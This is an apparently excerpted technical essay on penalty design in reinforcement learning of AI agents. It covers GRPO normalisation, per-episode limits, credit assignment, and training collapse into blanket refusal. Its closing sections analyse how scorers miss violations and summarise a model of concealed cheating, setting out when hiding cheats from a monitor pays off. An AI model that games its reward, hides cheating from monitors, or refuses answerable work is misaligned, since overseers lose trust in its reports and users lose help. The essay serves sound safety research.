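A fixed weight can enforce a limit above zero if the penalty applies only to violations beyond the limit. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, train chat models this way. For the refund agent, with a limit of 1%, the score of a whole policy would be

average R − λ × max(violation rate − 0.01, 0)

Hesitant and Cautious now receive no penalty, while Careful loses 0.01λ and Shortcut 0.09λ. Among the four policies, Hesitant scores highest at every λ above 20. If the shop allows mixtures, the half-and-half mixture of Careful and Cautious alone scores highest at every λ above 15. The kink at the limit breaks the tie, because violations carry no penalty up to 1%, and beyond that the penalty for further violations exceeds the reward they gain.

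Pandit and colleagues prove that the best policy under such a score exceeds the limit by at most ε if λ is at least the maximum reward divided by ε. If task reward is between 0 and 1, λ = 1,000 guarantees an excess of at most a tenth of a percentage point. In practice, they used a moderate weight. Ramirez and colleagues explicitly exempt penalties on the excess from their criticism.

However, this formula uses the violation rate of the whole policy, which the optimiser has to estimate from a batch because it can't be measured from a single episode. If the true rate is close to 1%, a batch of 100 episodes will contain no violations about a third of the time, and the penalty then disappears for that batch.

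### Average limits and limits on each episode

All of the limits so far apply to an average. Averaging loses more information when the cost is a count or a measure of severity than when it only records whether a violation occurred. A limit on the average count, like a deduction per violation, treats ten violations in one episode the same as one violation in each of ten episodes.

Costs that can go below zero make this worse, because safe responses can offset unsafe ones in the average. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls this "safety compensation". In the paper, a learned model gives each chatbot response a cost, which is negative for safe responses and positive for unsafe ones. If one response costs −10 and another costs 5, the average is −2.5, which meets a limit of 0 even though the second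 response is unsafe. One experiment started from a language model whose average cost was already below the limit, although nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Further training with the limit on average cost did not make it safer.

Their remedy is to set negative costs to zero before averaging. The two responses then average 2.5, and extra caution in the first no longer offsets the cost of the second. The method of Pandit and colleagues instead averages first and then ignores anything under the limit, so it would register no violation in this pair.

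Simulated robots show a similar pattern. In *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*, Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026) trained a simulated car to reach goals while avoiding hazards. When they limited the average cost, the car met the limit on average but often exceeded it in single episodes, sometimes reaching more than twice the limit. When they instead penalised the excess within each episode, large overruns became rarer and the reward fell only slightly.

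Marking violations only as yes or no stops mild and severe cases from offsetting each other, but a low violation rate with one kind of customer can still offset a high rate with another. If customers who have moved house make up 5% of the total, an agent that skips the identity check in 40% of conversations with them, and never with anyone else, has an overall violation rate of 2%.

### Four training methods compared episode by episode

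*Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* (Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley, 2026) tested the difference directly in Craftax, a survival game in which an agent gathers resources and fights or avoids creatures. In the main task, a violation was killing a harmless creature such as a cow. Killing provided easy food, but the agent could farm instead. Without any penalty, agents killed at least one such creature in 95% of episodes and averaged 37.1 points.

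They compared four ways of training:

- a fixed penalty of 10 points per violation, in some versions with an early end to the episode
- a weighted sum of game reward and violations, at five different weights
- an adaptive multiplier with a limit on the average number of violations per episode
- a per-episode budget, where the game reward counts only if the episode contains no more than k violations, and each violation also costs something

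The study used 183 training runs across three dilemmas, with three runs per setting and a billion game steps per run. A single detector then counted every violation by every agent in the same environment, over about 2,400 episodes per setting.

On average reward and average violations, the four methods were indistinguishable. All of them gave up about 5 to 6 points to bring violations close to zero. Singh and colleagues expected this, because any combination of averages that a per-episode method can reach is also within reach of methods that work on averages. So they compared agents with similar average rewards and looked at how the violations fell across episodes:

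| Training method | Average reward | Episodes with a violation | Episodes with two or more | Average violations in the worst tenth of episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-episode budget of 1 | 34.2 | 56% | 0.4% | 1.04 |
| Average limit of 0.5 | 34.3 | 48% | 1.3% | 1.14 |
| Weighted sum | 35.3 | 76% | 13.8% | 2.20 |

The per-episode agent almost never went over its budget, but it broke the rule in more episodes than the agent with the average limit, because its budget allowed one violation, which it used.

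The large contrast with the weighted sum is partly due to that agent's looser trade-off between reward and violations. It earned about a point more than the other two agents and committed violations nearly twice as often per step. The adaptive agent is the fairer comparison, and there the gap is between 1.3% and 0.4% of episodes. In a second dilemma, about cutting down too many trees, 55% of episodes had more than one violation under the average limit, against 10% under the per-episode budget. Singh and colleagues consider this the weaker test, partly because one of the training runs collapsed.

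The budget agent could see a running tally of its reward and violations, but the tally doesn't explain why it did better. An agent trained on a weighted sum with the same tally behaved like the other weighted-sum agents, so the scoring rule made the difference.

The per-episode budget still scores each episode by a fixed rule, and the optimiser averages those scores. It produces a result that the weighted sum does not, because the second violation in an episode lowers the score far more than the first. A developer whose limit applies to single episodes can therefore often keep a fixed scoring rule and change how the penalty grows with the number of violations.

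### When a weighted sum is enough

The outer-edge argument is weak when the limit is exactly zero. The most successful policy with no violations is always on the outer edge, at its left end, so a large enough λ selects it as long as the other policies' violation rates are bounded away from zero. In the cosine problem, a limit of zero would make x = 0 the right answer, and any coefficient above 1 gives that answer. In Craftax, the plain 10-point penalty without early endings reduced violations to about 1% of episodes, with an average reward of 31.8. The strictest per-episode score reduced them to almost none, with an average reward of 30.9. The case against fixed weights is strongest for limits such as "at most 1%", which suit rules that an agent will sometimes break by accident.

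A weighted sum is also right when the developer has a true exchange rate and no limit. If the shop would accept one more violation in return for 12 more resolved requests, then Careful is better than Hesitant, and a score that never selects Hesitant is correct. Ramirez and colleagues accept penalties for such soft preferences and for quantities with no clear threshold. Singh and colleagues similarly accept a limit on the average for resources such as electricity or bandwidth, where high use in one episode is offset by low use in another.

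A fixed penalty can also work if the task loss and the violations are both convex functions of whatever the optimiser adjusts. Ramirez and colleagues prove that, under standard conditions, the right coefficient then makes the constrained solution a minimiser of the weighted sum, and the only one if the task loss is strictly convex. Convexity rarely holds for neural networks, and even when it does, the developer still has to find the coefficient, the task that took seven training runs.

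Constrained methods have drawbacks. Their estimates of the violation rate are noisy, and training can oscillate. An agent that meets a limit on its training tasks may exceed it on new ones, though this is also true of agents trained with fixed penalties. These drawbacks matter little to a developer choosing among a few finished candidates, who can easily discard those over the limit and keep the most successful of the rest.

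Ramirez and colleagues' remaining argument, which holds for any shape of trade-off, is about accountability. Raising a violation limit from 1% to 2% visibly relaxes a requirement, whereas lowering λ from 15 to 10 looks like tuning a training setting. A developer who prefers a fixed penalty can get most of this benefit by writing down the acceptable violation rate before training, then testing the finished agent against it.

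## How reinforcement learning turns a penalty into behaviour

The break-even arithmetic assumes an optimiser that finds the policy with the best average score. Reinforcement learning instead makes many small changes to a model, each based on a limited number of episodes. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) also rescales the scores before using them, so a penalty of 100 may reduce violations little more than a penalty of 10.

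### One training step

For each task in a batch, GRPO works as follows:

1. The agent attempts the same task several times. These episodes form a group.
2. The scorer gives each episode a score, here S = R − λV.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean score from each score.
4. It divides each result by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread. The outcome is the episode's advantage.
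5. It adjusts the model's weights so that everything the model wrote in episodes with a positive advantage becomes more probable, and everything it wrote in episodes with a negative advantage becomes less probable. A larger advantage gives a stronger push.

Two safeguards limit the adjustment. One caps how much a single update can gain by changing a token's probability, and the other pulls the model back towards a reference copy of itself. Older methods such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) also train a second network, called a critic, to predict the score. GRPO avoids training a critic by comparing each episode's score with the scores of the rest of its group.

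Suppose the refund agent handles the same request eight times. Four episodes succeed with the identity check done, three fail without breaking the rule, and one succeeds by skipping the check. At λ = 10 the scores are 1, 0 and −9, with a mean of −0.625 and a standard deviation of 3.20. A clean success therefore gets an advantage of 1.625/3.20, or about 0.51. The same calculation at other penalty weights gives this:

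| λ | Clean success | Clean failure | Success with a violation | Gap between clean success and clean failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.77 | −1.29 | +0.77 | 2.07 |
| 1 | +1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 | 2.00 |
| 5 | +0.63 | 0 | −2.53 | 0.63 |
| 10 | +0.51 | +0.20 | −2.62 | 0.31 |
| 100 | +0.39 | +0.36 | −2.65 | 0.03 |

With no penalty, GRPO reinforces skipping the check as strongly as doing the task properly. With a penalty of λ = 1, it discourages skipping the check exactly as much as failing the task without breaking any rules.

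At λ = 10, training reinforces clean failure. The violation brings the group's mean reward below zero, so an episode in which the agent apologised and gave up is better than average. In this group, that happens at any λ above 5. Clean success is still reinforced more strongly than clean failure, but the single violation has shrunk the gap between them from 2 to 0.31, removing most of the group's training signal about the task.

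However large λ is, the violation's advantage can't fall below −√7, or about −2.65. The eight advantages always sum to zero, and their squares sum to eight. If one advantage is −a, the other seven sum to a, so their squares sum to at least a²/7. This means a² + a²/7 can't exceed 8, so a can't exceed √7. Raising λ from 10 to 100 therefore adds almost nothing to the push against the violation, but it removes nine-tenths of the remaining task signal.

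In a group of G episodes, a single violator's advantage can go no lower than −√(G − 1), so larger groups can discourage the violation more strongly. Some training software uses the sample standard deviation instead, which reduces the largest possible advantage in a group of eight to 2.47, according to *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026).

Rescaling can also make a tiny penalty as strong as a huge one. If all eight episodes succeed and one breaks the rule, that episode's advantage is −√7 whether λ is 0.01 or 1,000. The scores differ only by the penalty, so dividing by their standard deviation cancels λ.

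### Dropping the division

Some developers leave out the division in step 4. In the group of eight, the advantages for clean success, clean failure and the violation are then +0.5, −0.5 and −0.5 at λ = 1, and +1.63, +0.63 and −8.38 at λ = 10. The gap between clean success and clean failure is 1 at every penalty weight, while the violation's advantage becomes more negative as λ grows. Clean failure still gets a positive advantage at λ = 10, because step 4 divides by a positive number and leaving it out doesn't change the sign.

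*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that subtracting the group's mean doesn't change what the algorithm is maximising, but the division does. Apart from a constant factor, the subtraction amounts to comparing each episode with the average of the others. Without the division, the average update points towards a higher average of S, so the break-even penalties mean what they did before, but with it they are only a rough guide.

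The drawback is that rare violations produce very large updates. At λ = 100, the violator's advantage is about −87. If the training software caps the total size of an update, one such episode can leave the rest of the batch with little effect on it.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, note that a variant called Dr. GRPO and the developers of DeepSeek-V3.2 leave out the division. They tested this change on a 1.5-billion-parameter model learning to call tools. The reward combined a score from −3 to 3 for correct tool calls with a score of 0 or 1 for the required output format. Over five runs, the model trained with standard GRPO produced the correct format 76% of the time on average, compared with 0% without the division, although tool-calling accuracy was nearly the same (29% against 30%).

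Liu and colleagues attribute this to unstable training. Another possible reason is that the division amplifies the format mark in groups where all the tool calls are equally good or bad, so removing the division weakens the mark's effect. A small penalty for breaking a rule could lose its effect in the same way.

### Combining before or after normalisation

Another option is to normalise task reward and violations, each with its own mean and standard deviation, and then combine them. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen et al., 2026) compares this with combining them first and then normalising.

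They first rewrite the ordinary GRPO advantage in terms of the separately normalised parts. Let Z_R and Z_V be the normalised task reward and violation mark, and let σ_R, σ_V and σ_S be the standard deviations of the task reward, the violation mark and the combined score within the group. Then

advantage = (σ_R/σ_S) Z_R − (λσ_V/σ_S) Z_V

The fractions in brackets are the weights that training applies. For the group of eight at λ = 10, they are 0.15 for the task and 1.03 for the rule. Raising λ raises σ_S, which appears in both denominators, so a heavier penalty for one rule reduces the weight on the task and on every other rule. Any component with a large scale can dominate σ_S. *CorrGRPO* (2026) gives an example with three rewards in which one accounts for about 91% of the variance used to compute the shared denominator.

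Girgis and colleagues' alternative removes the shared denominator:

advantage = w_R Z_R − w_V Z_V

The weights w_R and w_V are now exactly the ones the developer or the algorithm sets. Their method requires the weights to sum to 1, so a heavier penalty still reduces the task's weight, but by a known amount. The task signal can still be small. When w_V is ten times w_R, the gap between clean success and clean failure in the group of eight is 0.19, compared with 0.31 from combining first.

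Separate normalisation also changes how much a violation counts relative to a success. In the group of eight, a weight ratio of 10 acts like a penalty of 14.6 points. In a group with the same five successes but four violations, it acts like a penalty of 9.7 points, because σ_V is larger. Each violation is therefore penalised more heavily when violations are rarer. Girgis and colleagues accept that their method doesn't exactly preserve the original objective. A developer who has worked out a λ in points can't rely on either order to preserve it.

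#### The gridworld

Girgis and colleagues tested both orders in three settings. They mostly used adaptive multipliers, which are penalty weights that rise while violations exceed a limit and fall while violations are below it. In the first setting, an agent crossed a 10 × 10 grid to reach a goal. It had to avoid lava, which covered a fifth of the tiles, and keep its battery above 10%. The limit for each kind of violation was 1%.

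When the algorithm combined the scores before normalising them, both violation rates fell almost to zero early in training and stayed there, even though the multipliers were small. With separate normalisation, the rates settled near the limit, and training varied less across five runs. A sweep of fixed weights showed the same difference. When the scores were combined first, a lava weight of just 0.01 nearly eliminated visits to lava. With separate normalisation, visits fell gradually as the weight rose, and the agent reached the goal more often.

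The formula explains the sensitivity to such a small weight. The agent earned a reward only at the goal, so in many early groups every episode would have had the same task reward. In those groups σ_R is zero, so even a tiny penalty is applied at full strength. This overshoot could be welcome for a rule that must never be broken, but the developer didn't intend it and can't rely on it.

#### Driving and arithmetic

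In the driving tests, the same distortion hindered compliance with the rules. A 3-billion-parameter model planned trajectories under three constraints: cause no collisions, stay within the drivable area and follow the driving direction. The target was 99% compliance with each. When the algorithm combined the scores before normalising them, the multiplier for the drivable area rose almost to its maximum, yet compliance stayed below the target while the reward for progress kept rising. When the algorithm normalised the scores separately, compliance improved within about 1,000 steps.

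In the third setting, language models solved school arithmetic problems. The aim was to keep answers short, subject to limits on wrong answers and bad formatting.

| Test | Measure | Combined first | Normalised separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving, real scenes | Plans that stay in the drivable area | 88.7% | 92.8% |
| Driving, real scenes | Overall score | 0.743 | 0.774 |
| Driving, synthetic scenes | Overall score | 0.436 | 0.516 |
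| Arithmetic, 1.5-billion model | Correct answers | 64.0% | 71.2% |
| Arithmetic, 3-billion model | Correct answers | 75.1% | 80.2% |
| Arithmetic, 7-billion model | Correct answers | 73.1% | 88.7% |

These results favour separate normalisation. However, neither driving agent reached 99% in the drivable area, and Girgis and colleagues report variation between runs only for the gridworld. A version of PPO with adaptive multipliers and a critic did about as well in some tests, scoring 0.536 on the synthetic scenes and 89.1% with the largest arithmetic model.

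In the driving tests, 78.9% of the model's plans for real scenes stayed in the drivable area before reinforcement learning. Training with equal fixed weights reduced this to 62.5% when the scores were combined before normalisation and 66.1% when they were normalised separately, though progress along the route improved. A gate also lowered the overall score, from 0.651 to 0.612, which Girgis and colleagues attribute to its sparse learning signal.

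Normalising rewards separately doesn't guarantee that a weight has the effect its size suggests. Liu and colleagues trained a model to solve maths problems within a length limit. Cutting the weight on length from 1 to 0.5 barely changed how often answers exceeded the limit, because brevity was much easier to learn than correctness. The cut had a clear effect only when the weight reached 0.25. Giving the length reward only to correct answers worked better.

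Girgis and colleagues acknowledge that their method still requires the developer to choose limits that the agent can meet, and that a single impossible limit can stall progress on all the others.

### When a rule never fires

If no episode in a group breaks the rule, V is 0 for every episode and λ has no effect on the advantages. The agent can learn about the task from that group, but not about the rule. The same happens if all eight episodes break the rule, because each score and the mean fall by λ, leaving the advantages unchanged. Separate normalisation doesn't help, because a reward that is constant within a group contributes zero, as *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (2026) points out.

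Such groups are common. Careful, with its 2% violation rate, would produce no violations in 85% of groups of eight. At one violation per thousand episodes, 99% of groups would contain none. An agent that breaks a rule in 99% of episodes would break it in all eight episodes in 92% of groups.

Without the division, a large λ can compensate for the rarity of violations, because each one produces a correspondingly large update. The division keeps a lone violator's advantage from falling below −√7, however rare the violation and however large the penalty. In groups without violations, training still reinforces whatever helps with the task. If hurrying the identity check helps, training can encourage it until violations become common enough for the penalty to counteract the task reward.

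Li and Shi build their method, RLVP, on this need for differences within a group. When R is 0 or 1, task reward alone teaches nothing if every attempt fails, as often happens early in training, or if every attempt succeeds, as happens late. At a group size of eight, *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* puts the share of such silent groups at 44%. Li and Shi consider adding a second signal Φ, with weight β, to the task reward R. The variance of the total within a group is

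Var(R) + β² Var(Φ) + 2β Cov(R, Φ)

When every attempt gets the same task reward, the first and last terms are zero. Only the second term remains, so the extra signal helps only if it differs between attempts.

Penalties for bad actions usually meet this condition early in training, when some attempts contain the action and others don't. Rewards for partial progress may not meet it. On a set of software repairs, none of a 30-billion-parameter model's 156 attempts passed any of the hidden tests, so the model would have learned nothing from a reward for the share of tests passed. But the condition also implies that a model learns less from a penalty as the penalty succeeds, because violations become rare.

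Li and Shi measured the effect on chains of four file operations. Training on success alone produced no useful update in 65% of steps. DAPO, a method that discards groups with identical scores and samples new ones, reduced that share to 54% but generated 5.6 times as many episodes. Adding penalties for breaking procedural rules and credits for following them reduced the share to 8%.

Neither penalties nor credits can teach an action that the agent never tries. In another of their tests, the agent had to read an access file and request permission before writing to a protected file. If it skipped this, the write silently did nothing. The untrained model never read the access file, even with the rule in its prompt, and agents trained only with rewards never succeeded. When a single demonstration of the correct procedure was added during training, the agent succeeded on every new case. A refund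 agent that never checks identity would also need to see the check done before a reward could reinforce it.

### Blame for the episode or for the action

GRPO gives the same advantage to everything the model wrote in an episode. When one of the refund agent's eight episodes breaks the rule at λ = 10, the greeting, the correct order lookup and the unchecked refund in that episode all get an advantage of −2.62. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) describes this problem in long tasks, where one wrong tool call on the third turn penalises dozens of later correct actions just as much.

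Credit assignment means working out which actions deserve the credit or blame for a result. Over many episodes, some of the misplaced blame cancels out for actions such as a polite greeting, which appear in good and bad episodes alike. It doesn't cancel out for actions that are more common in bad episodes but don't cause the bad result.

*When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) documents this in models that solve maths problems by running code. Failed episodes contained more tool-call text per turn than successful ones, partly because the models retried after errors. The paper proves that tool calls in a group then receive negative credit overall, even if most of the group's episodes succeed. The negative credit also falls on calls that worked before a later mistake in reasoning. During training, a 3-billion-parameter model kept using tools about as often, but a smaller share of its calls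 ran successfully, and its accuracy eventually fell below that of a model trained without tools.

The paper's remedy raises the advantages of tool calls whenever their average in a group is negative. It also compares attempts with and without tools, and trains the model again on calls from earlier successes. Together, these changes raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on six maths benchmarks from 28.6% to 33.2%. Removing the first change lowered average accuracy by 3 percentage points.

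The refund agent could go wrong in the same way. When Careful accepts too little evidence in an identity check, a penalty on the whole episode discourages both starting the check and accepting the evidence. Since only episodes with a refund can contain an unchecked refund, the penalty also discourages refunds in general.

#### Penalising the offending action

Li and Shi attach the penalty to the offending action. A fixed program inspects each action and the state before it. If the action breaks a rule, the program subtracts λ from the advantage of that action's text alone. If the action fulfils a requirement, such as completing an identity check, the program adds a credit of β. The method normalises these signals separately from task reward, which still applies to the whole episode.

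This is a different optimisation problem from maximising the penalised score. The penalty makes an unchecked refund less likely in the situation where it occurred, but doesn't affect the earlier choices that led there. An agent is therefore less likely to learn to turn away hard cases at the start, though it may still learn to stop just before the risky command. It also won't learn from the penalty to avoid situations where a violation becomes likely. The break-even weights for whole episodes don't apply to this penalty.

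Li and Shi's main realistic test was TerminalBench, in which an agent runs real commands in an isolated computer system. They penalised destructive commands, such as deleting a database, and trained a 4-billion-parameter model five times with the penalty and five times on task success alone:

| Measure | With the penalty | Task success only |
|---|---|---|
| Task success | 9.7% | 12.2% |
| Violations per episode | 0.66 | 3.71 |
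| Productive actions per episode | about 13 | about 4 |

The penalty reduced violations almost sixfold, and not because the agent did less. The difference in success is within the variation between runs. But the model could rarely solve these tasks, so the test can't show whether a capable agent would solve fewer tasks in order to follow the rules. The agent also still issued 0.66 destructive commands per episode, which is far too many for a rule meant to hold without exception. Li and Shi got close to zero violations in their simpler simulated tasks, with models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters.

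The TerminalBench comparison shows that a penalty on actions is better than no penalty, but it doesn't show that it is better than a penalty on episodes. The closest evidence for that second claim comes from the file-operation chains, where adding the same rule signals to the episode's total score doubled the number of episodes needed to reach a set success rate. However, this result measures how fast the agent learned the task, not how often it broke rules.

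#### When the visible error is not the cause

The action that breaks a rule isn't always where the agent made its mistake. *Of Errors and Echoes* (Diao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a customer who wants item A and will pay only by gift card. The agent selects item B, checks B's stock, continues with B after the mismatch becomes visible, switches to A and then charges a credit card. Penalising every step that involves item B would count one mistake several times and punish the stock check, which was reasonable given what the agent could see.

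The method splits the penalty for the wrong item between selecting it and failing to correct it. It gives some credit for switching to A, but no more than a set fraction of the penalty for the error. Otherwise an agent could gain reward by making mistakes and then fixing them. A credit for identity checks needs a similar cap, or a refund agent could pay the refund first, check identity afterwards and still receive the credit.

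With an 8-billion-parameter model, this method scored 9.5 points higher on τ²-bench than training on the final reward alone. Penalising only the first error in each episode achieved most of that gain, scoring 2.8 points below the full method. These scores measure task completion, not violations of critical rules. The method also depends on a language model to assign blame, and an agent can learn to fool such a model. For a rule as simple as "check before refunding", a program can identify the offending command without a language model.

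### How training ends in inaction

If λ is too large, refusal can be the best policy, but training can also lead an agent to refuse when another policy would score higher. *Abstention as an Action* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows this with the exam-style scoring that Kalai and colleagues proposed, where a wrong answer loses λ points and declining scores 0.

In one experiment, a 1.5-billion-parameter model was trained on a mixture of easy and hard questions, chosen so that answering everything would lose points on average. The model learned to decline both kinds, although the best policy was to answer the easy questions and decline only the hard ones. On 500 easy questions kept out of training, its median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps in all three runs. When forced to answer those questions, the model was still right 94% to 97% of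 the time.

In a control experiment, Che and colleagues removed the reward signal from the hard questions, and the median stayed at 1.000. So the model had learned a general habit of declining from its losses on hard questions. The habit is difficult to reverse, because an agent that almost never answers rarely discovers that answering can earn reward. The safeguard that pulls the model towards its reference copy weakens at the same rate as the reward signal, so it doesn't restore the lost answers. Average reward rises towards zero throughout, so the training curve looks like steady improvement.

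A 7-billion-parameter model collapsed just as fast, stayed collapsed for about 6,000 steps and then recovered. All these runs used short factual questions and one model family, and the model had to choose at the first token whether to answer or decline. Che and colleagues did not test agents that can refuse in their own words or partway through a task.

These runs did not divide by the standard deviation, so GRPO's rescaling can't have caused the collapse. Dividing does cause a different error when most attempts are refusals. If seven attempts decline and one answers, the lone answer gets +√7 if it is right and −√7 if it is wrong, whatever the penalty λ. Every penalty then acts like a penalty of 1, so training favours answering whenever the model is right more than half the time. At λ = 4.5, the score favours answering only when the model is right more than 82% of the time.

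For the refund agent at λ = 20, the best policy is to decline customers who argue about the check. But clean successes with these customers are at least seven times as common as violations, so when a group contains one attempt and seven refusals, GRPO would usually reinforce the attempt. Che and colleagues' analysis suggests that the agent would keep making roughly one such attempt per group, so how often it takes the risk would depend on the group size.

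Their remedy is to make the model answer every question in training and report its confidence, and to decide afterwards which answers to withhold. This raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 43% to 69%. An agent that acts in the world could safely train this way only in a simulation, where a bad refund loses no real money.

#### Penalties without a task reward

Li and Shi use the term "inaction trap" for training in which the agent avoids penalties by doing nothing. Their clearest example comes from theorem proving, where a program called Lean checks each step of a proof. In three runs, the 30-billion-parameter model received a penalty for each invalid step and no task reward, so it could avoid all penalties by attempting nothing. All three runs ended with zero success.

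When a credit for progress was added to this penalty, two of three runs still collapsed, and the third reached perfect success. Three other signals that contained no penalty avoided collapse in every run. Part of the problem may be that the penalty was for invalid steps, which are a normal part of searching for a proof. Good service, by contrast, never requires an unchecked refund.

On τ-bench's airline customer service tasks, Li and Shi trained an agent with general rules, such as confirming before making a call, and within a few training steps it stopped making the risky calls altogether. Rules taken from the airline's policy avoided this collapse, but agents trained with them earned less reward on average than one trained on task success alone.

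#### Four design rules

Li and Shi draw four recommendations from these experiments:

1. Penalise specific actions that a program can check, and never a lack of progress. The easiest way to avoid unproductive steps is to take no steps.
2. Keep task reward as the main reason to act. In groups where every attempt fails, a penalty may be the only active signal, and on its own it leads to inaction.
3. Pair each penalty with a credit for the correct action, so that the agent learns what to do as well as what to avoid. Removing the credit slowed learning and made it less stable.
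4. Make sure that the agent sometimes performs the correct action early in training, with a few demonstrations if necessary, and choose a target that it can't satisfy by a trick.

They also recommend fading out the penalties and credits once the agent follows the rules reliably, because keeping them in place produced long, overcautious episodes in some tasks. That seems risky for a critical rule, because once the penalty is gone, the agent no longer loses any score for breaking the rule to raise task success.

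The evidence for the complete recipe comes mostly from small models in simulated tasks. Li and Shi designed it for agents that learn from real phone calls, but they haven't tested it on any such agents. They wrote the rules by hand. They also caution that the effect sizes varied too much between theorem-proving runs to be precise.

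## When the score misses violations

A program or a language model inspects each episode and sets the violation mark, V, and either can miss a violation. The optimiser uses only the recorded mark, so if the shop's scorer misses an unchecked refund, training treats the episode as an ordinary success. The detection rate is the share of real violations that the scorer records. A low rate weakens the penalty, and a rate that differs between policies can change which policy scores highest.

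### Even and uneven detection

If the scorer catches the same share D of every kind of violation and never flags a clean episode, a policy with violation rate v loses λDv points on average. Missing violations therefore has the same effect as lowering the penalty weight from λ to λD. At a detection rate of 25%, a weight of 20 has the effect of a weight of 5, and the range of weights at which Careful scores best moves from 2.5–15 to 10–60. A developer who knows D can correct for this by dividing the intended weight by D.

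The general guarantee weakens by the same factor. At λ = 5, the best-scoring policy has recorded violations in at most 20% of episodes, but with a detection rate of 25%, it could have actual violations in up to 80%.

Uneven detection is harder to correct. Suppose the scorer catches all of Careful's slips but only some of Shortcut's violations:

| Share of Shortcut's violations recorded | Shortcut's recorded violation rate | Careful beats Shortcut when λ is above | Careful beats Cautious when λ is below |
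|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% | 2.5 | 15 |
| 50% | 5% | 6.7 | 15 |
| 25% | 2.5% | 40 | 15 |
| 15% | 1.5% | no value | 15 |

When the scorer catches 25% of Shortcut's violations, Shortcut has the best score below λ = 20 and Cautious does above it. No λ gives Careful the best score once the scorer catches less than a third of Shortcut's violations. Below a fifth, Shortcut has fewer recorded violations than Careful, so raising λ increases Shortcut's lead over Careful.

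No penalty weight fixes this, because λ multiplies a count that is already wrong. The developer has to improve the scorer, or at least measure its detection rate for each policy separately. One way to measure it is to check by hand a random sample of the episodes that the scorer passed. In the 25% case, about one in 13 of Shortcut's passed episodes contains a violation, so a sample of 200 would include about 15 such episodes, while the same check on Careful would find none.

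False alarms mostly cancel out in the comparison if the scorer flags every policy's clean episodes equally often. But an oversensitive scorer is more likely to flag episodes in which the agent attempts a difficult check than those in which it apologises. If it wrongly flags another 2% of Careful's episodes, Careful's recorded rate doubles to 4% and its interval shrinks to 3.3–7.5.

### What training reinforces

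Under GRPO, raising the penalty cannot always make up for violations that the scorer misses. In the earlier group of eight episodes, four are clean successes, three are clean failures and one is a success that skips the identity check. If the scorer misses the violation, that episode gets an advantage of +0.77, the same as a clean success. If the scorer catches it, the advantage is −2.62 at λ = 10 and cannot fall below −2.65, however large the penalty.

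At a detection rate of 25%, the average over many such groups is about −0.07, so training barely discourages skipping the check. Below about 23%, the average is positive at every λ, and training makes skipping more common.

Without the division by the standard deviation, a larger penalty can make up for missed violations. In the same group, training then discourages skipping on average whenever λD exceeds 0.43, so at a detection rate of 10%, any λ above 4.3 is enough. The exact figures depend on the mix of episodes in the group, but the limit on λ's effect comes from the division itself.

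### Lucky prompts

Even a perfect scorer can only count violations that occur during the test. A prompt that leads to a violation in 10% of episodes on average has a 12% chance of completing 20 episodes without one (0.9²⁰). If a prompt search tries 50 prompts like that, about six can be expected to finish without a violation, and the chance that at least one will is 99.8%.

Suppose all of Shortcut's violations occur in successful episodes. The search then tends to pick a Shortcut prompt with no recorded violations. Such a prompt scores about 0.89 on average in its test, whatever the penalty weight λ, although its true average at λ = 5 is 0.40. A Careful prompt with no recorded violations scores about 0.69. Raising λ eliminates only the Shortcut prompts with recorded violations.

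A prompt that leads to violations in 10% of episodes is easy to detect with a longer test, since it has less than a one in 30,000 chance of getting through 100 episodes without one. A true rate of 1% is much harder to rule out, because it produces no violations in 100 episodes 37% of the time. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, a developer needs about 300 episodes with no recorded violations, or about 1,200 if the scorer catches only a quarter of violations.

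These episodes must be new and run after the search has chosen its winner. The 300-episode bound also assumes a single candidate. If 20 finalists each have a true rate of 1%, on average one of them will pass a 300-episode test. Testing each finalist on 600 episodes reduces the chance that any of them will pass to below 5%.

### A model of concealed cheating

A scorer can miss violations by chance or because of fixed blind spots, even if the agent doesn't adapt to it. *Fixed or just hidden?* (Hochberg, 2026) models what happens when training can also favour violations that the scorer catches less often.

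In the model, an agent trains on a series of tasks, some of which have no honest solution. On each task it can work honestly, cheat overtly, cheat in a concealed way, or report that the task is impossible. Success earns 1 point. Cheating subtracts k points, and concealing it subtracts a further c. The monitor catches overt cheating with probability d_O and concealed cheating with probability d_K. "Concealed" means only that d_K is lower than d_O, for whatever reason.

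Hochberg's basic penalty withholds the reward when the monitor catches a cheat, which makes it a gate. The average payoffs of cheating are then:

- overt cheating: 1 − d_O − k
- concealed cheating: 1 − d_K − c − k

Concealed cheating yields a higher net reward than overt cheating if d_O − d_K > c, that is, if concealment avoids more in expected penalties than it takes away in reward. On an impossible task, where giving up yields 0, the penalty removes concealed cheating only if d_K > 1 − c − k. If c + k = 0.03, the monitor has to catch more than 97% of concealed cheating.

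A larger penalty can still deter concealed cheating on impossible tasks. Suppose a detected cheat loses the reward and a further φ points as a fine. If the monitor never flags honest behaviour, the fine deters this cheating when φd_K exceeds what the cheating earned under the gate. In Hochberg's example, the monitor catches a tenth of concealed cheating and total costs are 0.03, so the fine must be more than 0.87/0.10 = 8.7 times the reward. This is equivalent to a fixed deduction λ of about 9.7.

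So a scalable penalty can deter violations that the scorer rarely detects, which agrees with Gans and Holden. Hochberg warns that no fine is large enough unless the monitor flags concealed cheating more often than honest work. Hochberg also warns that the necessary fine depends on d_K, which the developer can't work out from the monitor's flags alone. Until the fine is large enough, increasing it only widens the advantage of concealed over overt cheating.

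#### Which tasks are at risk

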